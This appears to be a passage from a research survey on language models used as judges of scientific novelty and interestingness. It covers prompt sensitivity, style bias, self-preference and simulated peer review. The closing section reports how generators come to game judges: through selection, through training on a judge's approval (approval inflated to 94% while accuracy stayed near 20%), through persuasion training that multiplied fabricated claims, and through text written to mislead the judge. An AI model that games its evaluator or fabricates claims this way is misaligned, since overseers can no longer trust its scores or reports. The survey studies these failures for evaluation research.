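To test the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs over about five hours without being told which ideas were machine-written. The sample concentrated on pairs whose labels were most likely to be wrong. It contained all 21 generated pairs that Opus 4.6 had failed to judge correctly under the standard prompt, four of its errors on ideas by GPT-5.4, and five pairs it had judged correctly. The professor chose the human idea all 30 times and considered none of the machine-written ideas novel.

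One of those ideas was to treat the amount of supervision in machine learning as a continuous scale and combine several existing training objectives accordingly. The professor called it a vague combination of standard things and cited an earlier paper.

For the ideas by Sonnet 4.5, then, either Opus 4.6 or the professor supports every label. This is decent evidence, but it depends on one person, who may have guessed from the writing which ideas were machine-written. The assumption is also less safe for stronger generators. The judges generally did worse against machine-written ideas than against weak human papers, and they scored below chance against some generators. Ideas from GPT-5 were about as hard for them as ideas from the newer GPT-5.4. In some of these apparent errors, the machine's idea could really have been more novel.

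The evidence of instability doesn't depend on the labels. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 86 of the 154 generated pairs when the sentence about reviewers was removed from the prompt. At most one of the two verdicts on each of those 86 pairs can be right, so the two prompts together produced at least 86 errors. At least one prompt therefore produced errors on 43 or more of the 154 pairs (28%).

A judge could consistently give different answers to the two prompts, since reviewers may call an idea novel when it isn't. But a developer might reasonably use either prompt to measure novelty, and with GPT-5.4 that choice would change the result on more than half of the generated pairs, sometimes to or from a tie.

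Another test, which needed no labels, had the six judges compare Opus 4.5's ideas with Sonnet 4.5's, and GPT-5.4's with GPT-5.1's, under the standard prompt and three alternatives. Switching the prompt reversed or otherwise changed 13% to 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Opus 4.5's ideas won 38.3% of the comparisons under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the reviewer prompt, so a researcher could have concluded from the same ideas that either generator was more original, depending on the prompt.

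The GPT judges were steadier here. Changing their prompts altered 13% to 25% of verdicts and moved the stronger generator's share of wins by at most 7.1 points. GPT-5.4, which was very erratic when comparing human ideas with machine-written ones, was among the more consistent judges when both ideas were machine-written. This also suggests that authorship contributed to the 52.6-point drop. The result is mildly encouraging for open-ended search, which mostly compares machine-written artifacts, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

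### Ideas judged one at a time

Pairwise judging was more stable than pointwise judging on human papers, but it lost that advantage on generated ideas. In pointwise judging, which is the kind a search needs, four of the six judges scored higher on generated ideas than on human papers. Opus 4.6's macro-F1 rose from 80.5 on human papers to 88.9 on generated ideas, Opus 4.5's from 70.7 to 78.4, Sonnet 4.5's from 60.7 to 69.1, and GPT-5.4's from 66.6 to 70.5. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed. Random guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50.

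Machine authorship does not always make work harder to judge. The reported scores imply that Opus 4.6 accepted 32 of the 145 less novel human papers as novel, but only 4 of the 154 machine-written ideas. Ideas that Sonnet 4.5 produced without any help were apparently easier to reject than the less novel human papers. A pipeline that develops its ideas over many rounds might produce harder cases.

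GPT-5.4 accepted none of the machine-written ideas, but it also rejected 84 of the 154 novel papers. At that rate, it would discard more than half of the good proposals in a search. With the plain pairwise prompt, the same model preferred 76 of those machine-written ideas to papers that reviewers had praised.

Prompt changes moved the pointwise scores by up to about 13 points, sometimes in opposite directions for different judges. Deleting the warnings from the standard prompt, including the one about strung-together methods, raised GPT-5.4's score on human papers by 10 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by nearly 7. Deleting the definition of novelty as well left GPT-5.4's score about 5 points below its level with the standard prompt.

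The warnings had a clearer effect on generated pairs. Removing them lowered the accuracy of all six judges by 6 to 21 points, while results on human pairs mostly changed little. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that machine-written ideas more often have the fault the warnings describe. A developer who knows how a generator tends to fail can therefore help the judge by warning it. In a search that keeps changing, someone would have to notice each new fault before they could warn the judge about it.

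### Searching the literature

A judge that doesn't know the relevant literature might do better if given it. In the retrieval condition, a search tool found five abstracts related to each idea, all published before March 2025. The cutoff kept out preprints of the papers being judged.

The retrieved abstracts helped some judges but not others. On generated pairs, Opus 4.5 gained about 16 points, the largest improvement, while GPT-5.4 lost about 5. Retrieval therefore made less difference than the choice of prompt.

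In pointwise judging on the generated set, retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into errors and, based on its overall scores, corrected about 25 wrong ones. The researchers read ten of the 22 new errors and found that the judge had relied too heavily on the retrieved papers. One idea combined two known methods for comparing probability distributions, and its reviewers had praised the combination. GPT-5.4 agreed with them without retrieval, but after reading a paper on each method, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of the two.

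GPT-5.4 also made the opposite error, wrongly accepting an idea as novel. Sonnet 4.5 proposed a system that learned about taste and smell by relating them to images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first judged this to be a broad combination of known parts. It then read five related papers, found that none covered the whole proposal, and accepted it as novel. The retrieval prompt made this mistake more likely because it defined novelty in relation to the supplied papers.

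OMNI-EPIC's judge also compares each new task with retrieved neighbors, so it could make the same mistake and approve a routine combination because no single neighbor contains all of it.

Sternlicht and colleagues also considered whether their retrieval was too weak. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, the highest reasoning setting and unlimited web searches. It reached a macro-F1 of 78 on the generated set, 11 points behind Opus 4.6 with five supplied abstracts and about level with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, at ten times the cost. A recent model with ample access to the literature can therefore still judge novelty worse than an older one. We can't tell from this comparison how much searching helped GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model and the search method both changed.

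More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Reducing it lowered scores by at most 7 points and usually made no clear difference. Opus 4.6 did 6.7 points worse on single human papers when it reasoned less, but GPT-5.4 did 6.0 points better. If a judge applies an unsuitable standard, more reasoning may only make it apply that standard more thoroughly.

### Purpose-built novelty checkers

Some researchers have built more elaborate systems for checking novelty. The Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) presented in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, works as follows:

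1. A language model extracts keywords and possible titles from the idea, and the system uses these and the idea's full text to search for papers.
2. Embeddings narrow the results to the 100 papers closest to the idea.
3. A language model ranks these by how well they match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation, and the system keeps ten.
4. The judge compares the idea with the ten papers, guided by examples that experts have labeled, and decides whether it is novel.

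In the original test, with GPT-4o as the judge, the system's final step agreed with expert labels on 81% of 32 ideas. Prompts from two earlier systems, AI Researcher and the AI Scientist, reached 78% and 47%. However, the test favored the new system because the people who labeled the test ideas had also labeled the system's examples, and most of the ideas came from one generator. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge both points. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model, with the AI Researcher prompt dropping from 78% to 56% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o.

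Sternlicht and colleagues ran the Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist's checker with newer judges and compared both checkers with ordinary prompts. The next table gives results on the generated set. The numbers of accepted ideas are inferred from the reported F1 scores, and the cost is for judging all 308 ideas.

| Method | Judge | Novel papers accepted, of 154 | Machine-written ideas accepted, of 154 | Macro-F1 | Cost |
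|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, less reasoning | Opus 4.6 | 111 | 1 | 85.4 | $2.59 |
| Standard prompt | Opus 4.6 | 124 | 4 | 88.9 | $14.74 |
| AI Scientist's checker | Opus 4.6 | 139 | 54 | 77.2 | $82.05 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | Opus 4.6 | 139 | 89 | 64.2 | $30.66 |
| Standard prompt, less reasoning | GPT-5.4 | 88 | 3 | 76.6 | $4.77 |
| Standard prompt | GPT-5.4 | 70 | 0 | 70.5 | $15.68 |
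| AI Scientist's checker | GPT-5.4 | 23 | 0 | 48.1 | $28.41 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | GPT-5.4 | 142 | 117 | 52.6 | $31.10 |

The prompt that was cheapest to run beat both checkers on the machine-written and human sets, whichever judge was used. Its lead ranged from 8 to 29 points.

The Idea Novelty Checker accepted too many ideas, partly because its standard was looser. Its instructions define an idea as novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from that of every retrieved paper. Many routine ideas would pass that test without being novel enough for a leading conference, which is what Sternlicht and colleagues were measuring. A stricter definition might recover some of the lost accuracy. The AI Scientist's checker had no consistent standard. With Opus 4.6 it accepted 54 of the machine-written ideas, while with GPT-5.4 it accepted none and also rejected 131 of the 154 novel papers.

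### Research questions by people and by GPT-5.5

A full research idea is hard to judge because its value depends partly on whether the method would work. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied research questions instead. They derived 1,434 questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers published from January 2025 to April 2026. Few papers state their question outright, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each question from the paper's contributions and the gaps in earlier work that the paper addressed. Human checkers examined 50 of the questions and found that the papers addressed all of them.

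Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and proposed five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, how well they addressed a gap, and non-obviousness, meaning how far a question goes beyond what any reader would ask next. The judges scored questions one at a time and side by side.

The scoring format affected the results, mainly for Gemini. When Gemini scored questions separately, it rated GPT-5.5's best question higher than the authors' on non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When it compared the questions side by side, the figure rose to 79.3%. With DeepSeek as the judge, the figure rose only from 43.3% to 53.3%, and the equivalent figure for originality fell slightly, from 56.7% to 51.4%.

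Part of this preference comes from the design, which compares the best of five machine-written questions with a single question by the authors. If a judge scored all six at random, without ties, a machine-written question would score highest in five cases out of six, or 83%. The high rates alone therefore don't show that the judges favored machine-written questions.

The better evidence is a blind comparison in which two experts and the two judges assessed the same 50 cases for non-obviousness.

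| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

If the judges' scores tracked what experts value, choosing the best of five should have helped GPT-5.5 with the experts too. Self-preference also probably doesn't explain Gemini's verdicts, since Gemini had worded the authors' questions.

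Only two experts judged the cases, and they agreed on just 60% of them. Two people choosing independently, with the same overall preferences as these experts, would agree about 49% of the time, so the experts' agreement on individual cases was weak. The second expert's preference, 28 cases to 19, could easily be due to chance.

The experts leaned toward the authors' questions and the judges toward GPT-5.5's, which is enough to explain why agreement between an expert and a judge was only 22% to 40%. Those figures are slightly higher than the overall preferences alone would predict, and there was little other pattern in who liked which question. The study is good evidence of a difference in general taste, at least between the first expert and the judges, but weak evidence about any particular verdict.

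### Narrow questions

The experts said that many machine-written questions looked like research gaps but stayed too close to the papers they came from. For example, a question about how one particular training method fails is narrower than one about how to keep such training stable in general.

Embeddings did not detect this. The authors' questions were slightly more similar to the earlier papers than the machine-written ones. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the same two judges to score how much each question depended on its source, again from 0 to 3, with lower scores for broader questions. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.17. In the 50 cases that the experts had seen, Gemini judged the authors' question broader 82% of the time, and DeepSeek 90%.

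So the judges could recognize narrowness when asked about it, but they did not count it against a question's novelty and may even have rewarded it. When the researchers removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt Gemini used to generate questions, its dependence score fell from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as the authors'. Its non-obviousness score, as judged by Gemini itself, fell from 1.81 to 1.46. A narrow question can contain many specific details that are not in the earlier papers, and a judge may mistake these for originality.

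It is less certain that narrowness explains the experts' choices. The first expert's preferences matched the judges' verdicts on breadth in 72% to 76% of cases, but the second expert's matched in only 46% to 50%. Most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, because both the experts and the breadth scores usually favored the authors.

The result was similar in fifty cases that used the broader questions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts still preferred the authors' questions, by 62% to 24% and 56% to 36%. As a judge, Gemini preferred the machine-written questions by 50% to 22%, and DeepSeek was almost evenly divided, at 40% to 38%. Broadening the questions did not change the experts' preference, so the machine-written questions must also have lacked something else.

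This problem could be worse in an open-ended search that generates further questions from approved ones than in a single round of idea generation, because the search could fill its archive with small variations that the judge had labeled new.

### Answers from newer models

A search may replace its generator with a better one while keeping the same judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied what then happens to models trained specifically as judges. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. Their main tests used competition-style mathematics problems with known solutions. The weaker generators solved 17% to 26% of these problems, and the stronger, mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

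Both answers in a pair came from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model. It also had to choose correctly in both orders. If J is a judge trained on weak generators' answers, the measure of how well it copes with progress is

accuracy of J on strong answers − accuracy of J on weak answers.

This was negative for all three models under all three training methods, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points. A loss could simply mean that stronger models' errors are harder to spot. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained new judges on the stronger generators' answers and tested them on the same material. Accuracy rose in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so unfamiliarity caused at least part of the loss.

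Retraining with direct preference optimization, which shows a model both good and bad examples of judging, more than made up for the loss in all three models. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows only good examples, recovered little or only half of the loss in the two smaller models.

Continual training takes the old judge and trains it further on the new answers. The researchers tried this with direct preference optimization only.

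| Judge | Gain on strong answers from a new judge | Gain from continual training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Mistral 24B | 4.4 points | 3.7 points |

Updating the old judge was about as good as starting again for two of the models and half as good for Llama. A retrained judge also remained usable on older answers, where its accuracy differed from the old judge's by −3.3 to +2.1 points.

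New questions lowered the judges' accuracy more than new generators did. Accuracy was typically 2 to 10 points lower on questions the judges had not seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen. A judge may learn the solution to a problem during training, which would help it assess any answer to that problem, whichever generator wrote it. In an open-ended search the judge would not have this advantage, because each new task is also a new question.

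These were small models trained to recognize correct answers, so the losses may not be the same size in large prompted models that judge novelty. Retraining the judges, which was the remedy, is harder to transfer. Singh and colleagues could do it because every mathematics problem had a known solution, which determined the correct verdict for any new pair of answers. A judge of interestingness would need fresh human opinions each time the generator improved.

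## Tests that change the style and keep the content

Retraining a judge takes new human opinions, but testing whether style affects its scores takes very few. A researcher writes the same idea in several styles and has the judge score each version. If the substance is the same, any difference between the scores is an error, whatever the right score is. In one such test, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote ideas as short plans, which changed their judges' pointwise macro-F1 by up to about 8 points.

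A judge can pass such a test by ignoring the ideas altogether. If it gives everything 5 out of 10, no change of style will affect its scores. Write s(c, w) for the score of content c in wording w. A sound judge has to meet two conditions:

- Invariance: s(c, w) = s(c, w′) for any two wordings of the same content.
- Sensitivity: s(c, w) > s(c′, w′) whenever c is the better idea, even if w′ is the more persuasive wording.

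A judge that always answers 5 meets the first condition but fails the second. To test sensitivity, researchers need pairs of ideas in which one is known to be better. They can make these pairs by damaging an idea, which is much easier than establishing how good the original was.

### SciStyleBench

SciStyleBench, a benchmark from August 2026, tests both conditions. It has 600 scientific ideas with 15 variants of each. Some variants are reference versions, such as a plain restatement. Others change only the style, presenting the idea verbosely, overconfidently or as part of a grand narrative. A third group changes the substance or the logic, and a fourth combines weaker substance with more persuasive writing. The judges score each variant on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity in three settings: with no background material, with fixed background on the field, and with material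 retrieved for that idea, for a total of 27,000 cases.

Two annotators checked 320 pairs of originals and variants and found that the variant kept the scientific substance in 93.1% of them. For the most extreme style, "ultimate hype", the figure was 87.5%, and only 82.5% of those pairs seemed equal in quality. A small part of the measured style bias may therefore be a fair response to changed content.

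The benchmark has three measures:

- The style bias index (SBI) measures how much scores move when only the style changes. Lower is better.
- The substance recognition rate (SRR) measures how reliably the judge registers differences in substance. Higher is better.
- The adversarial win rate (AWR) measures how well the judge's preferences hold up against misleading variants, such as a damaged idea in persuasive prose. Higher is better.

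The next table shows the published results for four general-purpose judges, averaged over the three background conditions. The columns marked "with extractor" show the effect of a remedy described below.

| Judge | SBI | SBI with extractor | SRR | SRR with extractor | AWR | AWR with extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
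| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.759 | 0.554 | 0.899 |

The unaided judges varied widely. Style affected the larger Qwen model less than the smaller one, but the larger model was also much worse at recognizing substance. The measures have to be used together, because a test of invariance alone would have ranked OpenReviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write peer reviews, first. With fixed background material, its SBI was only 0.078, the lowest of any unaided judge, but its SRR and AWR were both zero.

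Retrieved material had a similar but milder effect, making the judges steadier but no more discerning. It cut the four judges' average SBI from 0.73 to 0.32, with most of the drop coming from Llama, but their average SRR also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44.

Style affected some criteria more than others. The SBI was 1.185 for clarity and 0.702 for feasibility. If the overall SBI of 0.566 is a plain average of the five criteria, the other three, including novelty, average about 0.31. Some of the change in clarity scores is also justified, because a verbose rewrite is less clear. The overall SBI therefore probably overstates how much style distorts judgments of novelty.

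Even so, the distortion is large enough to change which ideas a pipeline would select. In the benchmark's rankings of all 600 ideas in each style, the style changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30, or about five ideas. Changes of rhetoric and framing shifted ranks by 1.94 places on average, about two-thirds as much as changes of substance or logic, which shifted them by 2.95.

### Telling the judge about the style

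The benchmark comes with a remedy called SciStyleExtractor. This small language model identifies the style in which an idea is written and estimates how far the text departs from a neutral presentation. The judge then receives the idea, this description and an instruction to guard against bias. The judge's weights stay the same. The developers trained the extractor on 2,000 pairs of texts, using a larger model as its teacher.

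Simpler approaches did less well. Asking the judge to think about style before scoring made the average SBI slightly worse, at 0.581, and barely improved the other measures. Having a strong language model with no special training describe the style raised the AWR to 0.853 but also raised the SBI to 0.999. The developers suspect overcorrection, since a judge given too many warnings about hype may start to penalize writing just for being lively.

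The trained extractor improved recognition of substance for every judge in the table, but it reduced average style bias (SBI) by only 11%. Style bias fell in the two smaller judges and rose in the two larger ones, nearly doubling in Qwen3.5-27B. A developer with a strong judge would therefore get better recognition of substance but also more style bias.

Rankings also moved more with the extractor (2.82 places on average) than without it (2.12). Some of that movement is desirable, since a judge should rank an idea lower when it detects that the idea's substance has been damaged. But style still changed the order of ideas, and the extractor learned from a limited set of styles that people had defined in advance. A search could drift into a style outside that set, especially if the generator learns from the judge's scores.

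### Self-preference and predictable text

Some styles, such as a language model's own, are harder to list because they consist of many small habits. Language models used as judges are reputed to prefer their own style. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this preference using conversations in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot responses. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, several of which showed little or no bias.

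Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens w₁, …, w_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as unsure of each token as if it had to pick among ten equally likely ones. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

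Most of the open models in the study chose the lower-perplexity response more often than people did, and this tendency was about as strong when neither response was their own. The study left GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, out of this analysis because its perplexities were not available. The evidence was also correlational, so the judges may have been responding to something that goes with predictability rather than to predictability itself. For example, fluent, competent answers may be both more predictable and better.

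Later work has cut down the size of the effect. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that a judge often picks its own wrong answer simply because it finds the question hard. They replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model, kept the opposing answer, and measured

P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks the other model's bad answer).

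Across reproductions of four earlier studies, errors unrelated to authorship accounted on average for about 90% of models' apparent preference for their own answers. Half of the results lost statistical significance once these errors were corrected for. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B had picked its own inferior answer 37.6% of the time, but only 4.9 percentage points of this remained after the correction. The remaining preference was larger in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was about zero or below in the three smallest models and 11.9 points in the 32-billion-parameter model.

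Self-preference can still be severe in a strong judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether computer programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38% of the tests that the code failed, compared with about 2% for unrelated models' code. A strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, which could explain some of this difference. But in comparisons with three other strong models, limited to tests that both models' code had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as writing without commas, most judges showed little self-preference.

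Predictability does not explain these results very well. Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by their perplexity for nine open judges and found no clear pattern in self-preference, although the estimates for high-perplexity outputs were very uncertain. Self-preference was more closely related to whether a judge recognized its own work. On the programming benchmark, judges that recognized their own output were 1.88 times as likely to excuse errors in it as in others' output. When they did not recognize it, they were 0.72 times as likely.

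*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested whether judges prefer more predictable text when they compare answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When perplexity was equal, the judge still tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones. Judges therefore seem to have a modest preference for predictable text, which is one of several causes of bias.

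### Whether predictability affects novelty scores

Even a modest preference for predictable text would be a problem in a judge of novelty, because new ideas are hard to predict. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the perplexity of more than two million papers, mostly from their abstracts, using open models whose training had ended shortly before the papers were published. Papers had higher perplexity than others if they appeared on year-end lists of breakthroughs, were nominated as surprising by a panel of scientists, or won awards at conferences.

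Perplexity might reflect unusual wording rather than unusual ideas, so Zhang and Evans replaced words in the abstracts with synonyms. This changed a paper's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that much of it comes from the content. The papers with the highest perplexity were overrepresented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, so a judge that either penalized or rewarded high perplexity would misjudge some of them. In the humanities, however, the most celebrated work was the least surprising. In the conference data, perplexity was very weakly related to average review scores, with correlations as low as 0.03.

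In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on novelty scores. They extracted the research puzzle from scientists' recent preprints, had 26 language models propose hypotheses, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings from those scientists. They then asked language models to rate the novelty of the machine-written hypotheses and the scientists' own from 1 to 9.

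| Judge | Authors' hypotheses | Machine-written hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.20 | 7.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.36 | 6.67 |

Judges would produce this result if they mistook familiar phrasing for merit, but other explanations also fit. An author's hypothesis may follow more naturally from the puzzle, since both came from the same paper. Machine-written hypotheses may also contain more specific detail, which seems to have impressed the judges of research questions in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so there is no expert judgment of the same comparison. The pointwise tests by Sternlicht and colleagues also showed that judges do not always favor machine-written work.

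The judges in this study judged novelty poorly. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any criterion, and encouraging the judges to use extreme scores did little to spread their ratings. When a judge compared two hypotheses directly, it agreed with the scientist on which was more novel 53% to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. A 14-billion-parameter model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences did up to 27% better than leading judge models, so the scientists' ratings contained a pattern that a model could learn.

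None of these studies tested whether a judge gives lower novelty scores to text that is harder for it to predict. This would be fairly simple to test with an open model by writing each idea in several ways, measuring the judge's perplexity on each version, and checking whether the novelty score falls as perplexity rises. For now, the suspicion that judges score new ideas lower because they are unpredictable is a reasonable inference from two separate findings.

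### Papers by people and by machines

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, tested whole papers in a simulated conference. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had a program built on two DeepSeek models write a matching paper from each one's keywords. The program searched the literature, chose an idea and designed experiments, but it predicted the results instead of running the experiments. No predicted improvement could exceed the one in the matching human paper.

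Three simulated reviewers then scored each paper from 1 to 10, read a simulated author reply and revised their scores, and a simulated area chair added a rating. Papers that averaged at least 6 were accepted. The latest version of the study uses three recent models as reviewers. On a separate set of 100 human-written papers, half accepted by ICLR, their decisions matched the conference's 66% to 80% of the time.

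| Reviewer | Average score, human / machine | Pairs won, human / machine | Accepted, human / machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 19% / 47% | 47% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 / 5.86 | 19% / 42% | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 29% / 43% | 47% / 71% |

The score differences are small, but they have a large effect on acceptance because many papers score near the threshold. All three reviewers favored papers about experiments that had never taken place, which they could not have known from the text. A judge who reads only the paper can therefore do little to establish that the work is sound.

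Li and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones on the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead. Two annotators with graduate training in computer science judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of the 30 judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Choosing these pairs exaggerates the disagreement, because they are the ones where the model reviewers were most likely to have erred. Thirty judgments are also too few to show that people generally prefer the human papers.

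The human and machine papers differ in content as well as style, so Li and colleagues also had a language model polish human papers without changing their results or other content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase comparable to the gap between human and machine papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that having a model rewrite each of 60 papers once raised scores by 0.45 points, though the model had also seen the review.

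Another difference had more to do with subject than style. The simulated reviewers scored papers about the risks and failures of models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even when human reviewers had scored them equally. GPT-5.5 did not score such papers higher after five rounds of revision. In an open-ended search, a judge with this tendency could discard a useful finding that something does not work.

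The preference for machine writing also depends on what the judge has to assess. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first for overall usefulness, but a Qwen judge rated them 310 on the Elo scale used for chess players, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a language model rewrite documents and asked a judge how relevant they were to a search query. The rewritten versions did not score higher than the originals. Relevance depends mostly on what a document is about, so style can influence that judgment less than a judgment of overall merit.

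### Biases that persist in recent judges

Some well-known biases have faded as models improved. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers, including models released in early 2026. On a benchmark of chatbot responses, the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two responses was below 0.011 for every judge. Studies from 2023 had found that length substantially influenced verdicts.

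Position bias has been more persistent. Norman and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. The figure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which is equivalent to favoring one position by about 69% to 31%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094, so newer models were not always better. Many judges were less consistent on harder material. The median share of verdicts that changed when the order was reversed rose from 9% on the chatbot benchmark to 17% on a benchmark of difficult reasoning and coding problems, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent.

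Repeating the question does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so it gave almost the same verdicts every time, including the biased ones. Nor does high agreement with people prove much. Norman and colleagues corrected for agreement by chance with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found that about 85% agreement on the chatbot benchmark corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Success on one benchmark was also a weak guide to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on chatbot responses and twentieth on the harder problems.

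The audit used a single pairwise prompt, switched off built-in reasoning in models that had it, and did not measure self-preference. Most judges in open-ended search score one artifact at a time, so position bias does not arise. Length might matter more for them than it did in these comparisons, because they have no second text to help them notice that the extra words add nothing.

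## Tests in which the judge is optimized against or deliberately misled

In the style tests, researchers chose how to reword each idea. In a search or a training run, the judge's verdicts determine which artifacts are kept. An error that was rare during validation can then become common, because the process selects for artifacts the judge overrates.

### Selection, training and deception

A program can optimize against a judge by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of worthless artifacts, and its errors on different artifacts are independent. If it evaluates 16 worthless artifacts, it approves at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. This happens without any change to the judge or the generator, because the program tends to keep the unusual candidates on which the judge fails.

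Training the generator on the judge's scores goes further, because each bad output the judge approves makes similar ones more likely. Even if nobody intends it, the generator may end up producing mostly artifacts of a type that was rare or absent when the judge was validated. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded language models only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, 100 training steps raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six.

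Finally, an author can try to mislead the judge with text that an ordinary author would have no reason to write. Someone who validated the judge on honest work would not have seen such text.

Open-ended search mostly applies selection, but repeats it over many rounds. This was enough to evolve the fooling images without training a generator. OMNI-EPIC also gives approved tasks back to the generator as examples, which may have some of the effect of training. Most of the experiments below use mathematics or programming problems instead of open-ended search, because researchers can use the known answers to measure how far the judge's score has moved from the truth.

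### Choosing the judge's favorite

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of selection alone. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged, without running them, whether they were correct. Correctness was then measured with hidden tests. For a single program, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on those tests. When the judge selected from all 16, the difference grew to 59 points. The selected programs passed 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single program, so almost all of the increase in approval was error.

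A larger judge reduced the problem. The difference after selection was 38 points with Qwen3-8B judging the same programs. It fell to 23 when the judge had to write its own solution before assessing the candidate. The same requirement made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong.

### Training on the judge's approval

Zhou also trained generators on a judge's verdicts, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B answered each problem several times with little reasoning allowed, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers without seeing the solution, and direct preference optimization made approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

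When the generator was instead rewarded for matching the known answer, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between accuracy and the judge's approval rate did not widen. Rewarding the judge's approval therefore caused the inflation. In a repetition with Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge, however, the inflation occurred in only three of five runs.

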